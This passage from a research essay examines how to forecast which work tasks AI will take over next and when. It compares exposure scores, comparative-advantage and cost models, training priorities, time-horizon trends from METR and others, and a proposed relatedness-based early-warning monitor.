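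The same division by 0.19 magnifies errors. An error of 0.02 in an ordinary correlation changes the partial correlation by about 0.1. With 96 models, the number with complete scores in Zhu's data, a partial correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so even the 0.21 for testing would be barely distinguishable from zero. In practice the uncertainty would be greater, because many configurations are versions of the same model and models from different companies tend to fail in the same ways. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove the effect of release date but leave fewer models to compare.

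Tasks that no model can do yet are a more basic problem, because every model scores zero on them. With no variation in scores, their correlation with any other task is undefined. These are often the tasks a forecaster wants to rank. Human data don't have this gap, since someone already does every job in O*NET. It would help to give models partial credit for incomplete work, or to estimate a new task's place from its demands, as Zhou and colleagues did for withheld tasks.

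A reliable partial correlation still wouldn't prove that ability carries over between tasks. Models may be good at both coding and testing because their developers trained them on both. A researcher could test for carry-over by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one is also trained to review contracts, and then comparing them on insurance policies, financial models and software tests. If the contract training helped most with insurance policies, and about equally little with the other two, that would be direct evidence of carry-over between related tasks.

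## What exposure scores, costs and training priorities predict

Even if AI's abilities carry over between related tasks, relatedness is only worth calculating if it improves on predictors that are easier to get. The most common are exposure scores. Forecasters could also look at the costs of using AI and of paying a person instead, and at which tasks AI companies train their models to do.

### How researchers build exposure scores

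Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has reviewed the main methods of scoring AI's effect on jobs. Frey and Osborne's, from 2013, was the first to cover the whole economy. They extended judgments on 70 occupations to the rest using nine O*NET ratings, which represented three things that machines were bad at: perceiving and handling objects, being creative, and dealing with people.

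Machines have since improved at all three. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which people found ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as jokes by other people. Frey and Osborne's scores are now interesting mainly as a forecast that is old enough to compare with what happened.

The economist Michael Webb measured exposure using patents instead of experts. He extracted verb-noun pairs from the text of AI patents and looked for matching pairs in O*NET's tasks. Patents from before generative AI often covered work such as sorting farm produce, so farming scored high, while sales and office work scored low. The same method can score exposure to robots or ordinary software, using patents for those technologies.

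Edward Felten and colleagues asked people online which of O*NET's human abilities each kind of AI benchmark was relevant to. They gave an occupation a high score if it depended on abilities linked to benchmarks where AI was improving. In 2023 they produced a version of the score for language models.

Most researchers now use a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published, also in 2023. They asked whether a model like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes. In a common version, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks.

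The exposure scores from before generative AI hardly agreed with one another, so they can't all have been good forecasts of the same thing. When Epoch AI compared the AI-focused ones, the two most similar shared only 8% of their variation, and the others were uncorrelated.

Exposure scores also don't include dates. Epoch AI points to expert surveys for those. In one from 2022, AI researchers' median guess was that machines would be able to do every task of a truck driver or retail salesperson within ten years. The median for the last occupation to become automatable was 80 years. Some researchers suggested this would be their own job, but four years later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

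### How the scores have fared

Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations (an automation probability of at least 70%) and 6% in moderate-risk ones (30% to 70%). Both groups did worse than the low-risk group, so the scores had some predictive value, but a higher score didn't mean a larger fall.

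A single occupation can shift these averages noticeably because each occupation counts equally. The high-risk group includes photographic models, whose number rose by 131%. Without them, the group's average would be about −6% instead of −3%. Some of the apparent successes may also be coincidences. The number of telemarketers halved, as one would expect, but the number of roofers' helpers also fell by 42%, and it is hard to see how AI could have caused that. The sample isn't typical either, because it comes from the 40 occupations with the highest scores for Copilot use and the 40 with the lowest.

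Epoch AI describes two other checks against later data, both concerning technology from before chatbots. Frey and Osborne's scores correlated with increases in the automation that workers reported in their jobs, but the scores had no additional predictive value once researchers accounted for simpler facts, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work. Webb's and Felten's scores did somewhat better. Firms with many exposed jobs advertised more AI positions and fewer openings for the exposed jobs.

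Newer scores have done better at predicting AI use. For *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, researchers split O*NET's tasks into about 99,000 subtasks. Three AI models rated each subtask at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They estimated how much of the working time AI could save (A), how much of the task it could complete without a person (B), and on how much of it people keep an advantage (C), all out of 100:

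exposure = [A + B + (100 − C)] ÷ 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 30%, the score would be (60 + 40 + (100 − 30)) ÷ 3 ≈ 57.

The researchers averaged these scores by occupation and compared them with the share of workers who use AI in 141 occupations, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues:

| Exposure score | Correlation with AI use |
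|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Agents | 0.57 |
| Change from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Felten's language-model score | 0.70 |
| Eloundou's score | 0.73 |

Ranking occupations in 2021 by their exposure to the older kind of machine learning would probably not have helped predict which workers would be using chatbots a few years later.

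Changes in exposure predict use better than levels do. Ranked by change, an occupation that goes from 10 to 40 is above one that goes from 30 to 50, although its final level is lower. The researchers attribute the better prediction to the survey being about generative AI, since subtracting the first-stage score leaves the exposure that generative AI added.

The study's own scores aren't forecasts, because the models rated the earlier stages after they had happened, and their training data may well have included reports of who was using AI for what. Felten's and Eloundou's scores are closer to forecasts, since they date from 2023 and the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026. Each set explains about half of the variation in use between occupations, which is good for scores more than two years old. However, the occupations that used AI most in 2025 may already have done so in 2023, in which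 case the scores described an existing pattern rather than predicted a change.

Comparing whole occupations also makes prediction easier, because AI can do so little of the work in some of them, such as roofing. At the level of tasks, Mouchel and colleagues found that a set of exposure scores from 2023 was barely better than chance at predicting which feasible tasks people used Claude for. So exposure scores can separate office work from roofing but are poor at ranking office tasks. If relatedness improves forecasts, it will probably be by improving that ranking.

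Predicting use is also different from predicting job losses. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found no significant fall in total employment from 2023 to 2026 in the occupations whose exposure rose more. However, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. Most of that fall came from office support and customer service, and little came from technical occupations, where AI's capabilities advanced the most.

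### Ranks, levels and digital work

Researchers now often use AI models to rate exposure, and the choice of model can change the result. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was to their job. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models agreed much more closely on the order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, which is encouraging for forecasting which tasks come first. But a headline such as "a third of jobs are highly exposed" depends mostly on which model did the rating.

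Henseke and colleagues tested whether the index predicted which workers said they used AI software. Workers at the 75th percentile of the index were 22.6 percentage points more likely to use it than workers at the 25th. When the researchers accounted for workers' use of other workplace technology, such as software for sharing information, the difference fell to 14.9 points. About a third of the link therefore seems to come from digital work in general rather than anything specific to AI.

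A relatedness forecast could easily have the same problem. Most tasks close to coding are also done on a computer, so density might predict AI use only because it picks out computer work. A fair test would compare tasks that are equally digital.

In the British survey, AI use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs between the last quarter of 2023 and the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth it went from 9% to 7%, which isn't a significant change. AI use was growing mainly where exposure was already high. But this evidence covers only a few months, the survey questioned different people in each period, and several of the models that rated the tasks came out later.

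The index has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities, so the jobs they rated safest tend to be the ones that current models rate as most exposed. A forecast based on the 2013 scores would have gotten the order in which language models would affect jobs largely backwards.

Chat records are a less reliable check than surveys, because the people who use a particular AI product aren't typical workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) calculated exposure from different companies' records and estimated its relationship with employment after the release of ChatGPT. Changing only the source of the records changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. One company's consumer and business records gave estimates with opposite signs. A predictor that does well on one company's records therefore needs to pass the same test on another's.

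### Characteristics of the task

A forecaster could also ask what kinds of task people choose to give AI, regardless of its abilities. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score O*NET tasks on 35 characteristics, such as how often people repeat the task and how much emotional effort it takes. Claude use correlated most strongly with how much a task involves coming up with ideas, but the correlation was only 0.173. People used Claude somewhat less for tasks with predictable outcomes (a correlation of −0.135). Use was almost unrelated to how much a task depends on social skills.

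A rank correlation of 0.173 means the characteristic accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks. This figure may understate its relationship with use, because the sample seems to include only tasks with some recorded use. A characteristic that separates those tasks from ones people never give to Claude would look weak in such a sample. In addition, the measure of use is a task's share of chats, which depends partly on how common the task is.

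The direction of these results is still informative. Claude's users more often gave it work that was less repetitive, whereas economists used to expect computers to take over routine tasks first, which was fairly accurate for earlier software. Older software may already do some of the routine work, or that work may now go through the API, which the study didn't cover.

### Comparative advantage

Even when AI can do a task, using it may not be worthwhile. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that, across 35 European countries, exposure led to more use where workers got more training and did more abstract work. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that prominent exposure scores were only weakly related to the AI use that workers reported in a representative survey of German employees. They argue that the scores measure the wrong kind of advantage.

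AI has an absolute advantage at a task if it does the task better or faster than a person, and exposure scores measure roughly this. It has a comparative advantage, in Lindenlaub and colleagues' sense, if it is also the more profitable choice compared with a particular worker. In simplified form, a firm uses AI for a task if:

AI productivity ÷ AI user cost > worker productivity ÷ wage

The user cost can be much more than the subscription price. For example, it could include the time people spend writing requests and checking answers.

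Ranking tasks by AI's speed advantage can give the wrong order of automation because it leaves out cost. Suppose a clerk enters 100 records an hour for $20, or 5 per dollar. AI enters 400 an hour, but its user cost is $100 an hour because someone has to check its entries, so it enters only 4 per dollar. The firm keeps the clerk, although AI is four times as fast. In the legal department, a paralegal reviews 2 contracts an hour for $40, or 0.05 per dollar. AI is only 1.5 times as fast, but it reviews 3 contracts an hour at a user cost of $50, or 0.06 per dollar, so the firm uses AI.

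Lindenlaub and colleagues quantify this in three steps. They estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay, using survey answers linked to other data on the workers and their employers. They convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity at each task. Then they infer each task's user cost from where people already use AI. If AI does a task well and having people do it is expensive, but workers rarely use AI for it, the user cost must be high.

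The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for a model based on exposure alone. Their results differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

One objection is that the user costs come from the same AI use that the index then explains. Suppose workers in one occupation only write letters and 60% of them use AI, while workers in another only keep accounts and 20% of them do. A researcher can choose a user cost for each task that reproduces both figures exactly. The index then explains all of the variation between the two occupations without having predicted either figure.

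Suppose a third occupation spends half its time on each task. Using costs inferred from the first two occupations, the model might predict that about 40% of the third's workers use AI. If the true figure is close to 40%, the costs reflect something about the tasks, but if it is 10%, they were specific to the first two occupations. The same should hold for real data. Many occupations share tasks, so a user cost inferred for a task can't be fitted to each occupation separately, and the 60% isn't true by construction.

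Some of the fit may still come from the model's flexibility. In an ordinary regression, k random variables will on average explain a share of k ÷ (n − 1) of the variation among n occupations. With 100 occupations and 40 freely chosen costs, that is about 40%, even if the costs are unrelated to the outcome. Lindenlaub and colleagues' model isn't an ordinary regression, and its structure limits how freely the costs can fit the data. But a model based on exposure alone is far less flexible, so comparing 60% with 14% overstates how much comparative advantage adds.

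The inferred costs also reflect anything else that keeps people from using AI. If a law requires a person to sign off on medical records, or if nurses dislike chatbots, the inferred user cost will be high. This matters much more for forecasting than for describing current use, because a subscription might get cheaper next year while the law stays the same.

Researchers could check the model fairly easily by inferring the costs from half of the occupations and predicting AI use in the other half, or by inferring them from one year's survey and predicting the change in use by the next. The second test would be harder and more relevant to forecasting. They could also measure some of the costs directly, for instance by timing how long people spend checking AI's work.

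If the model passed, it could forecast the order in which AI takes over tasks as well as how much AI is used. In the example, AI would take over the clerk's records once its user cost fell by 20%, to below $80 an hour, because 400 ÷ 80 = 5. A task that needs a 60% fall would come later. The model could also predict that the same task will go to AI in one occupation and stay with people in another where they do it more cheaply. A relatedness forecast that treats AI as a single worker with one task set can't predict that difference.

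### The price of using a model

The price businesses pay to use Claude through the API is an easily observed part of the user cost. They pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, so some tasks cost more than others. In data from August 2025, Anthropic found that across all tasks, more expensive ones tended to be more common, the opposite of what we would expect if price held back automation. For example, computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common.

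Expensive tasks may be common because they are valuable or because Claude is good at them. To allow for this, Anthropic compared tasks within the same broad occupational category and with similar patterns of use on its chat website. Among these, a task that cost 1% more was used 0.29% less. If this elasticity holds for larger changes, halving a task's cost would raise its use by 22% (2^0.29 = 1.22). Its cost would have to fall by a factor of more than 250 to raise its use from 20 to 100 per million, which would count as an entry under the double threshold suggested earlier.

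Anthropic calls this analysis preliminary. It covers only tasks that people already used Claude for, so it can't show whether price stops people from using Claude for other tasks at all. The differences in cost also come from how much text a task needs, not from changes in price, and long tasks may be rarer for many reasons besides cost. Still, the price of the model is probably a weak predictor of what businesses automate next.

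Access to information may matter more. Anthropic found that businesses give Claude much longer inputs for complex tasks. Providing this information is easy when it is all in one place, as the code for a program usually is. But a sales strategy for an important customer depends partly on what the sales staff remember from conversations with that customer. Two tasks could therefore need the same skills but differ greatly in how easily a firm can automate them, if one relies on documents on a server and the other on what people remember.

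### What AI companies train for

The predictors so far all take AI's abilities as given, but AI companies partly choose which abilities their models develop. They pay people to write examples, grade answers and write grading criteria, and they build practice environments that score a model's attempts at a task. If a company decides that contract review is worth a lot of money, it can train a model for that task directly, even if it has little in common with coding.

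Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, model the market for this kind of human work. Tasks belong to families, and each family j has a maturity k(j), which measures how much people's knowledge of the work has gone into AI systems. Maturity grows with the effort ℓ(j) that people put into the family and shrinks as the work changes:

k(j) next period = (1 − δ) × k(j) + g(ℓ(j))

The function g has diminishing returns, and δ is the share of maturity lost each period. For example, a new tax law would make some of the earlier training on tax returns useless. AI could get worse at a task if nobody keeps its training up to date. Forecasts of entry do not include this possibility.

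In the simplest version, each family has a value ω, and the best way to divide the effort makes the last hour equally valuable everywhere:

ω(i) × g′(ℓ(i)) = ω(j) × g′(ℓ(j))

Here g′ is the gain from a little more effort. Suppose g is the square root, and contract review is three times as valuable as software testing. Contract review should then get nine times as much effort, or 90% of the total if these are the only two families. The calculation doesn't use either family's similarity to coding.

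A second version allows task families to depend on one another, so that a weak one holds back the rest. Overall capability is then:

capability = [sum of ω(j) × k(j)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 1

If ρ is 0.5 and two equally valuable families have maturities of 4 and 1, a small improvement in the weaker family is worth twice as much as the same improvement in the stronger one. Developers should therefore work on their models' weaknesses. This is almost the opposite of the relatedness hypothesis, which predicts that AI will advance in areas close to its existing strengths.

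The two ideas are easier to reconcile if training on one task also improves related ones. Training on software tests would then be more valuable because it would also help with other software work, and a company might choose it for that reason. Ansari and colleagues leave this effect out of their equations, but they expect new task families to appear more often in digital work that comes in separate pieces, because companies can observe it and hire people to do parts of it. Since much of that work is close to software, training priorities and relatedness could often favor the same tasks.

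All this is theory, and direct evidence about training priorities is scarce because AI companies publish little about which tasks they pay to train on. Lee, Cheon and Kim's index of what people build agents to do provides some indirect evidence. It correlated more closely with tasks' suitability for reinforcement learning than with a common exposure score. Reinforcement learning needs results that a computer or a grader can judge, so this suggests agents are spreading fastest where success is easy to check. But the index covers a single month, and tasks that are easy to check are also easier for users to hand over, however the agents were trained.

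Evidence on products is clearer. In April 2025 Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude do longer research online. By August, internet and library research had grown about ninetyfold, from 0.003% to 0.27% of Claude chats. Someone who knew the company's plans could have predicted this rise without any measure of relatedness. Similarly, if AI companies started hiring many tax accountants to write marking criteria, tax work would be a reasonable guess for what agents automate next. Ansari and colleagues suggest tracking when new kinds of task appear on the platforms that organize this work and comparing the dates with model releases. A forecaster could also check whether AI use for those tasks rises afterwards.

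### Comparing the predictors

Few of these predictors have been tested on data from after the forecast was made. In the table, "level" means that a predictor estimates how much AI could do or how much people use it, but does not rank what will change next.

| Predictor | What it uses | Order or level | Test on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Judgments on 70 occupations and nine O*NET ratings | Level | US employment, 2019–2024: weak |
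| Webb's patent score | Matching words in patents and tasks | Level | Firms' hiring before chatbots: some support |
| Language-model exposure scores from 2023 | Ratings of tasks or abilities | Level | AI use in 2025–2026: about half of the variation between occupations |
| Change in exposure | Ratings of the same tasks at several stages of AI | Level | None; models rated the stages afterwards |
| Task characteristics | Ratings of 35 characteristics | Level | None |
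| Comparative advantage | Exposure, worker productivity, wages and inferred user costs | Level; order if user costs can be projected | None; the costs come from current use |
| Price of the model | API cost per task | Level | None |
| Training priorities | Value of tasks, and how easy they are to check | Order | None |
| Workflow neighbors | Whether AI does the steps before and after | Order | None |
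| Density | Proximity to tasks AI already does | Order | Exports, industries and programming skills, but not AI's tasks |

The 2023 exposure scores are the best baseline for a first test of density on AI, since nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened later. A researcher could take the office tasks rated fully exposed and drop those that people already used Claude for in early 2025. The remaining tasks all have the same exposure score, so if density predicted which ones people started using AI for by late 2026, it would add information that exposure doesn't provide. The researcher should then control for wages and a measure of how easy each task is to check, because tasks close to coding may simply be well paid and easy to check.

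## Sudden jumps and early warning

If density ranked office tasks correctly, a forecaster would know which tasks AI is likely to take on next, but not when. That gap is tolerable if AI gets a little better at each task every year, because people can see the change coming, but serious if AI can go from failing at a large group of tasks to doing them well within a few months.

### Whether AI improves in jumps

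Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps across a wide range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They call it a crashing wave when AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, and a rising tide when it improves gradually at nearly everything. They chose O*NET tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and had GPT-5 turn them into realistic requests of about 150 words. They collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

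The data cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The answers reached a 7 in 60% of cases, and success fell only slowly with the time a person would need:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0.75 for a 10-minute task, or a 68% chance of success, and 0.21 for a task of 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours), or a 55% chance. Around the average, a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower.

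Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in nearly all job families. This fits the rival hypothesis that AI improves at nearly everything at once. The success rate of the best models of each period on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in late 2025. If the trend continues, success will reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, or 85% to 96% if the answer has to match an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

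Success rates ranged across job families from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only tasks that involve writing. Of the three candidates from the start, contract review belongs to the lowest-scoring family, legal work. These averages don't separate the other two, software testing and financial modeling, because computer and mathematical tasks tied with business and financial ones at 55.6%. Length mattered most in personal care and engineering, and made no clear difference in half of the 22 families, including law.

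METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found much faster change on software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

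Success also falls more steeply with length on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues analyzed METR's earlier data and found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, four times as much as in their own data. A model that succeeds half the time at one task would succeed at a task ten times as long 25% of the time based on METR's data, and 43% of the time based on Mertens and colleagues' data.

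### Why the two studies differ

Leaving out the METR tasks that take a person a few seconds lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99, so these easy tasks explain little of the curve's steepness. People may have misjudged how long the O*NET tasks take, which would flatten the curve for those tasks. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which is implausible.

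The kind of work is a better explanation. METR's tasks include finding a subtle bug and implementing a known algorithm. In such tasks, each step depends on the ones before and a single mistake can spoil the result, so longer tasks have more chances to fail. By contrast, a memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

The form of the answer probably matters too. METR has AI agents carry out whole tasks and mostly checks the results automatically. Mertens and colleagues had people read a single reply, and they excluded work that requires opening files or talking to others over several rounds. A reader can miss an error that would stop a program from running, and this is likely to happen more often with long tasks, because 700 words can hardly contain everything a person would produce in 17 hours. By their curve, the 41 models together have a 50% time horizon of about 100 hours,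 while METR put the best model at about an hour in March 2025, but the two horizons measure different things.

Data from real agent work look more like METR's curve. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to compare forecasts with the task length at which its agents succeed 80% of the time, and his ratios put that length at about 12 minutes. Together, these figures imply that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.3. The estimate is rough because the two figures may cover different months, but it suggests that the steep curve is the better guide for agents and the flat curve is the better guide for text that a person will read before using.

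The difference matters for how surprising progress will be:

| | Mertens and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written work from most occupations | Mostly software and AI research |
| What the AI produces | One reply | The result of many steps with tools |
| Who judges it | A worker in the occupation | Mostly automatic checks |
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | 0.27 | 1.08 |
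| Time for the horizon to double | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Time for success at a task to go from 20% to 80% | About 7.7 years | About 2.6 years |

The last row is calculated from the two above it and assumes that METR's slope has stayed the same. It shows why doubling times can mislead. Mertens and colleagues have the shorter doubling time, even though success at any one of their tasks rises much more slowly. Their curve is flat, so a small improvement moves the horizon a long way. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

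By their figures, a worker would see AI get better at her tasks over most of a decade. By METR's figures, AI would go from succeeding at a task one time in five to four times in five in less than three years. Neither change would happen overnight, but if METR's figures are right, a government that takes two years to act would have little time to spare.

### Recognizing a jump

The evidence that progress has sped up is clearer than the evidence that it has become less smooth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days and noted that several much larger training runs had not led to any very large jumps. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. At that rate, a forecast that extended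 the seven-month trend, which implies growth of about 3.3 times a year, would be too low by a factor of three after one year.

Experienced forecasters have made errors of this kind. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so we can't tell from it which of her judgments was right.

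It is unclear whether the rise from five hours to 12 was a capability jump. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should have been about 6.4 hours. Twelve is nearly twice that, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data fit both the old trend and a very large jump. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

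The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An indicator based on METR's data should therefore track changes in the doubling time over several models. Detecting such a change takes months, which is too slow for early warning.

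The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much. If this is right, a warning should refer to something people care about directly, such as whether an agent can do a month's bookkeeping to an accountant's standard, rather than to a number of benchmark points.

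A faster trend may also be limited to a few kinds of work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Acceleration in those fields might be weak evidence of faster progress in contract negotiation.

### How smooth progress can lead to sudden use

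Even if capability rises smoothly, use can rise abruptly, because people start using a tool only once it is worth the trouble. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model this choice. In their model, an AI tool does a fixed mix of tasks, such as three parts drafting to one part research. Supervising it takes time that the worker could spend on her own work, so she uses it only if an hour of supervision gains her more than an hour of doing the work herself. With their definitions, the condition comes to:

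χ × cos(θ) > ϱ

Here χ is how much the tool produces per hour of supervision, and ϱ is the value of an hour of the worker's own work. The angle θ measures how far the tool's mix of tasks is from the mix that would help her most, which depends on what she is short of rather than how she spends her day. A lawyer who writes quickly but hates looking up precedents would gain more from help with research than with writing.

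Suppose ϱ is 1 and χ is below 1. Then no tool is worth using, however well it fits. When χ is 1.01, she would use any tool within 8 degrees of her ideal mix. That range grows to 11 degrees at 1.02 and 25 degrees at 1.10, so the first 1% above the threshold adds 8 degrees and the next 1% adds only 3. A small improvement can open up many uses if it comes just as the tool becomes worth supervising.

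Just above the threshold, the worker uses the tool for only part of her work, which makes the change less abrupt. The threshold also differs between workers and jobs, so total use would jump only if many thresholds were close together. Koren and colleagues don't test the model on data, and they leave out firms' rules about AI.

Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that many tasks could cross a threshold at around the same time. In mid-2024, the best models' success rate ranged only from 67% on very short tasks to 44% on tasks of about five days. At the recent pace, it would reach 90% on the short tasks in 2028 and on the long ones in early 2031. If every firm required 90%, AI would do almost none of this work unsupervised until 2028, and nearly all of it less than three years later. Firms' standards vary, which would spread the change out. Chaining would concentrate it, since a firm may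 hand over several steps at once when AI becomes reliable enough for all of them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a similar jump in software. He felt that two AI models released in November 2025 were only slightly better than earlier ones, but that the improvement had crossed "an invisible capability line" and made many harder coding problems solvable. This is one person's impression, but it fits the model well.

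Recording near misses, meaning tasks at which AI succeeds slightly less often than its users require, would be useful for early warning. If the number of near misses is growing, use of AI may be about to rise quickly even though it has barely moved so far. Usage records can't show this growth because they contain little about the tasks people have decided not to give to AI.

### What a monitor based on relatedness could do

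A forecaster could use density to decide which tasks to test. Each month, the forecaster would calculate the density of every task outside the AI task set, then have agents attempt the highest-scoring tasks to see whether AI can now do them. If agents began to review contracts well, for example, the forecaster would start testing whether they can review insurance policies.

If relatedness governs the order, few tasks with low density should enter the set at any one time. A burst of them would mean either that the map of proximities is wrong or that AI's ability has become more general. To tell which, the forecaster could look at what the new tasks have in common. If most involve scanned documents, developers have probably improved how models read images, and the map should take the format of the input into account. If the tasks have nothing in common except that they are about as hard as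 the ones AI already does, a general improvement is more likely, which is the possibility a government would want to know about.

Forecasters would have to rule out other causes before treating surprising entries as evidence of a broad change in ability. A new product feature, a different chat classifier or a company's decision to train on one neglected task could each produce such entries.

This alarm works only if density predicts entry in ordinary times. If AI already improves at nearly everything at once, as Mertens and colleagues found for written work, low-density tasks will keep entering and the alarm will sound constantly. A forecaster would need to show that the map has predicted entry for at least a year or two before treating its failure as a warning, and nobody has yet done this for AI.

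The ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected could provide a first check. A researcher could identify which activities the 2023 models did well, then test whether the 2025 models had improved most at related ones. Each task has only about nine ratings, too few to follow single tasks. Grouping the tasks into O*NET's 332 intermediate activities would give roughly 180 ratings per activity, or somewhat more because the study leaves out purely physical work. That should be enough to detect large differences.

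### An invented example

Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 tasks that AI doesn't yet do and flags the 100 with the highest density at the start of the year. The figures in this example are invented.

| Density | Tasks | Entries within a year | Share that entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (flagged) | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Middle | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Lowest | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |

The monitor caught 40 of the 80 entries and raised 60 false alarms. Flagging tasks at random would have caught about eight. The monitor's result would be good enough for choosing which tasks to test, since an unnecessary test does little harm, but not for telling the people who do the 100 flagged tasks to retrain.

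To detect a general improvement, the monitor also counts entries among the 500 tasks with the lowest density. The expected number is two per quarter, and six or more trigger an alarm. If entries are independent, chance alone will produce a false alarm in 1.7% of quarters, or about once in 15 years. But new models tend to bring several tasks into the set together. If entries came in groups of three, with the same average, there would be a false alarm in 14% of quarters, or about once every 21 months. After preparing for upheaval that didn't come three times in five years, a government would probably ignore the next alarm.

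Suppose a new model brings 150 tasks into the set in one quarter, regardless of their density. About 75 would come from the lowest group, so the alarm would clearly go off. But if all 100 flagged tasks and no others entered in one quarter, the economic effect could be nearly as large and the alarm would not go off. The monitor would also have to count total entries, because a jump can occur among the tasks the map predicts.

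Lead time depends on where the data come from. Suppose a company finishes training this model in January and releases it in May. Usage records for the summer, published in September, show people using it for new tasks, and large employers hand those tasks over to it the following March. The warning then comes eight months after the capability existed and six months before its main effect on jobs. If a retraining program takes a year to set up, that is six months too late. Tests of the public model in June would give nine months' notice, and tests of the unreleased model in February would give 13, which is just enough.

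### When AI does the research

These lead times assume that progress continues at roughly its present speed. AI systems that do AI research could change that speed. Any better research methods they find could improve a model at every task at once, so the gains might not follow any map of related tasks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). The 26% is the share rated 4,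 which means Claude leads the work. No category reached 5.

The rise may be partly a threshold effect. In August, Claude was already at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. If many tasks were close to the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement would have moved a large share of them across it. Claude's ratings of Claude may also be too generous, but that alone wouldn't produce such a steep rise unless the rater had become more generous over time.

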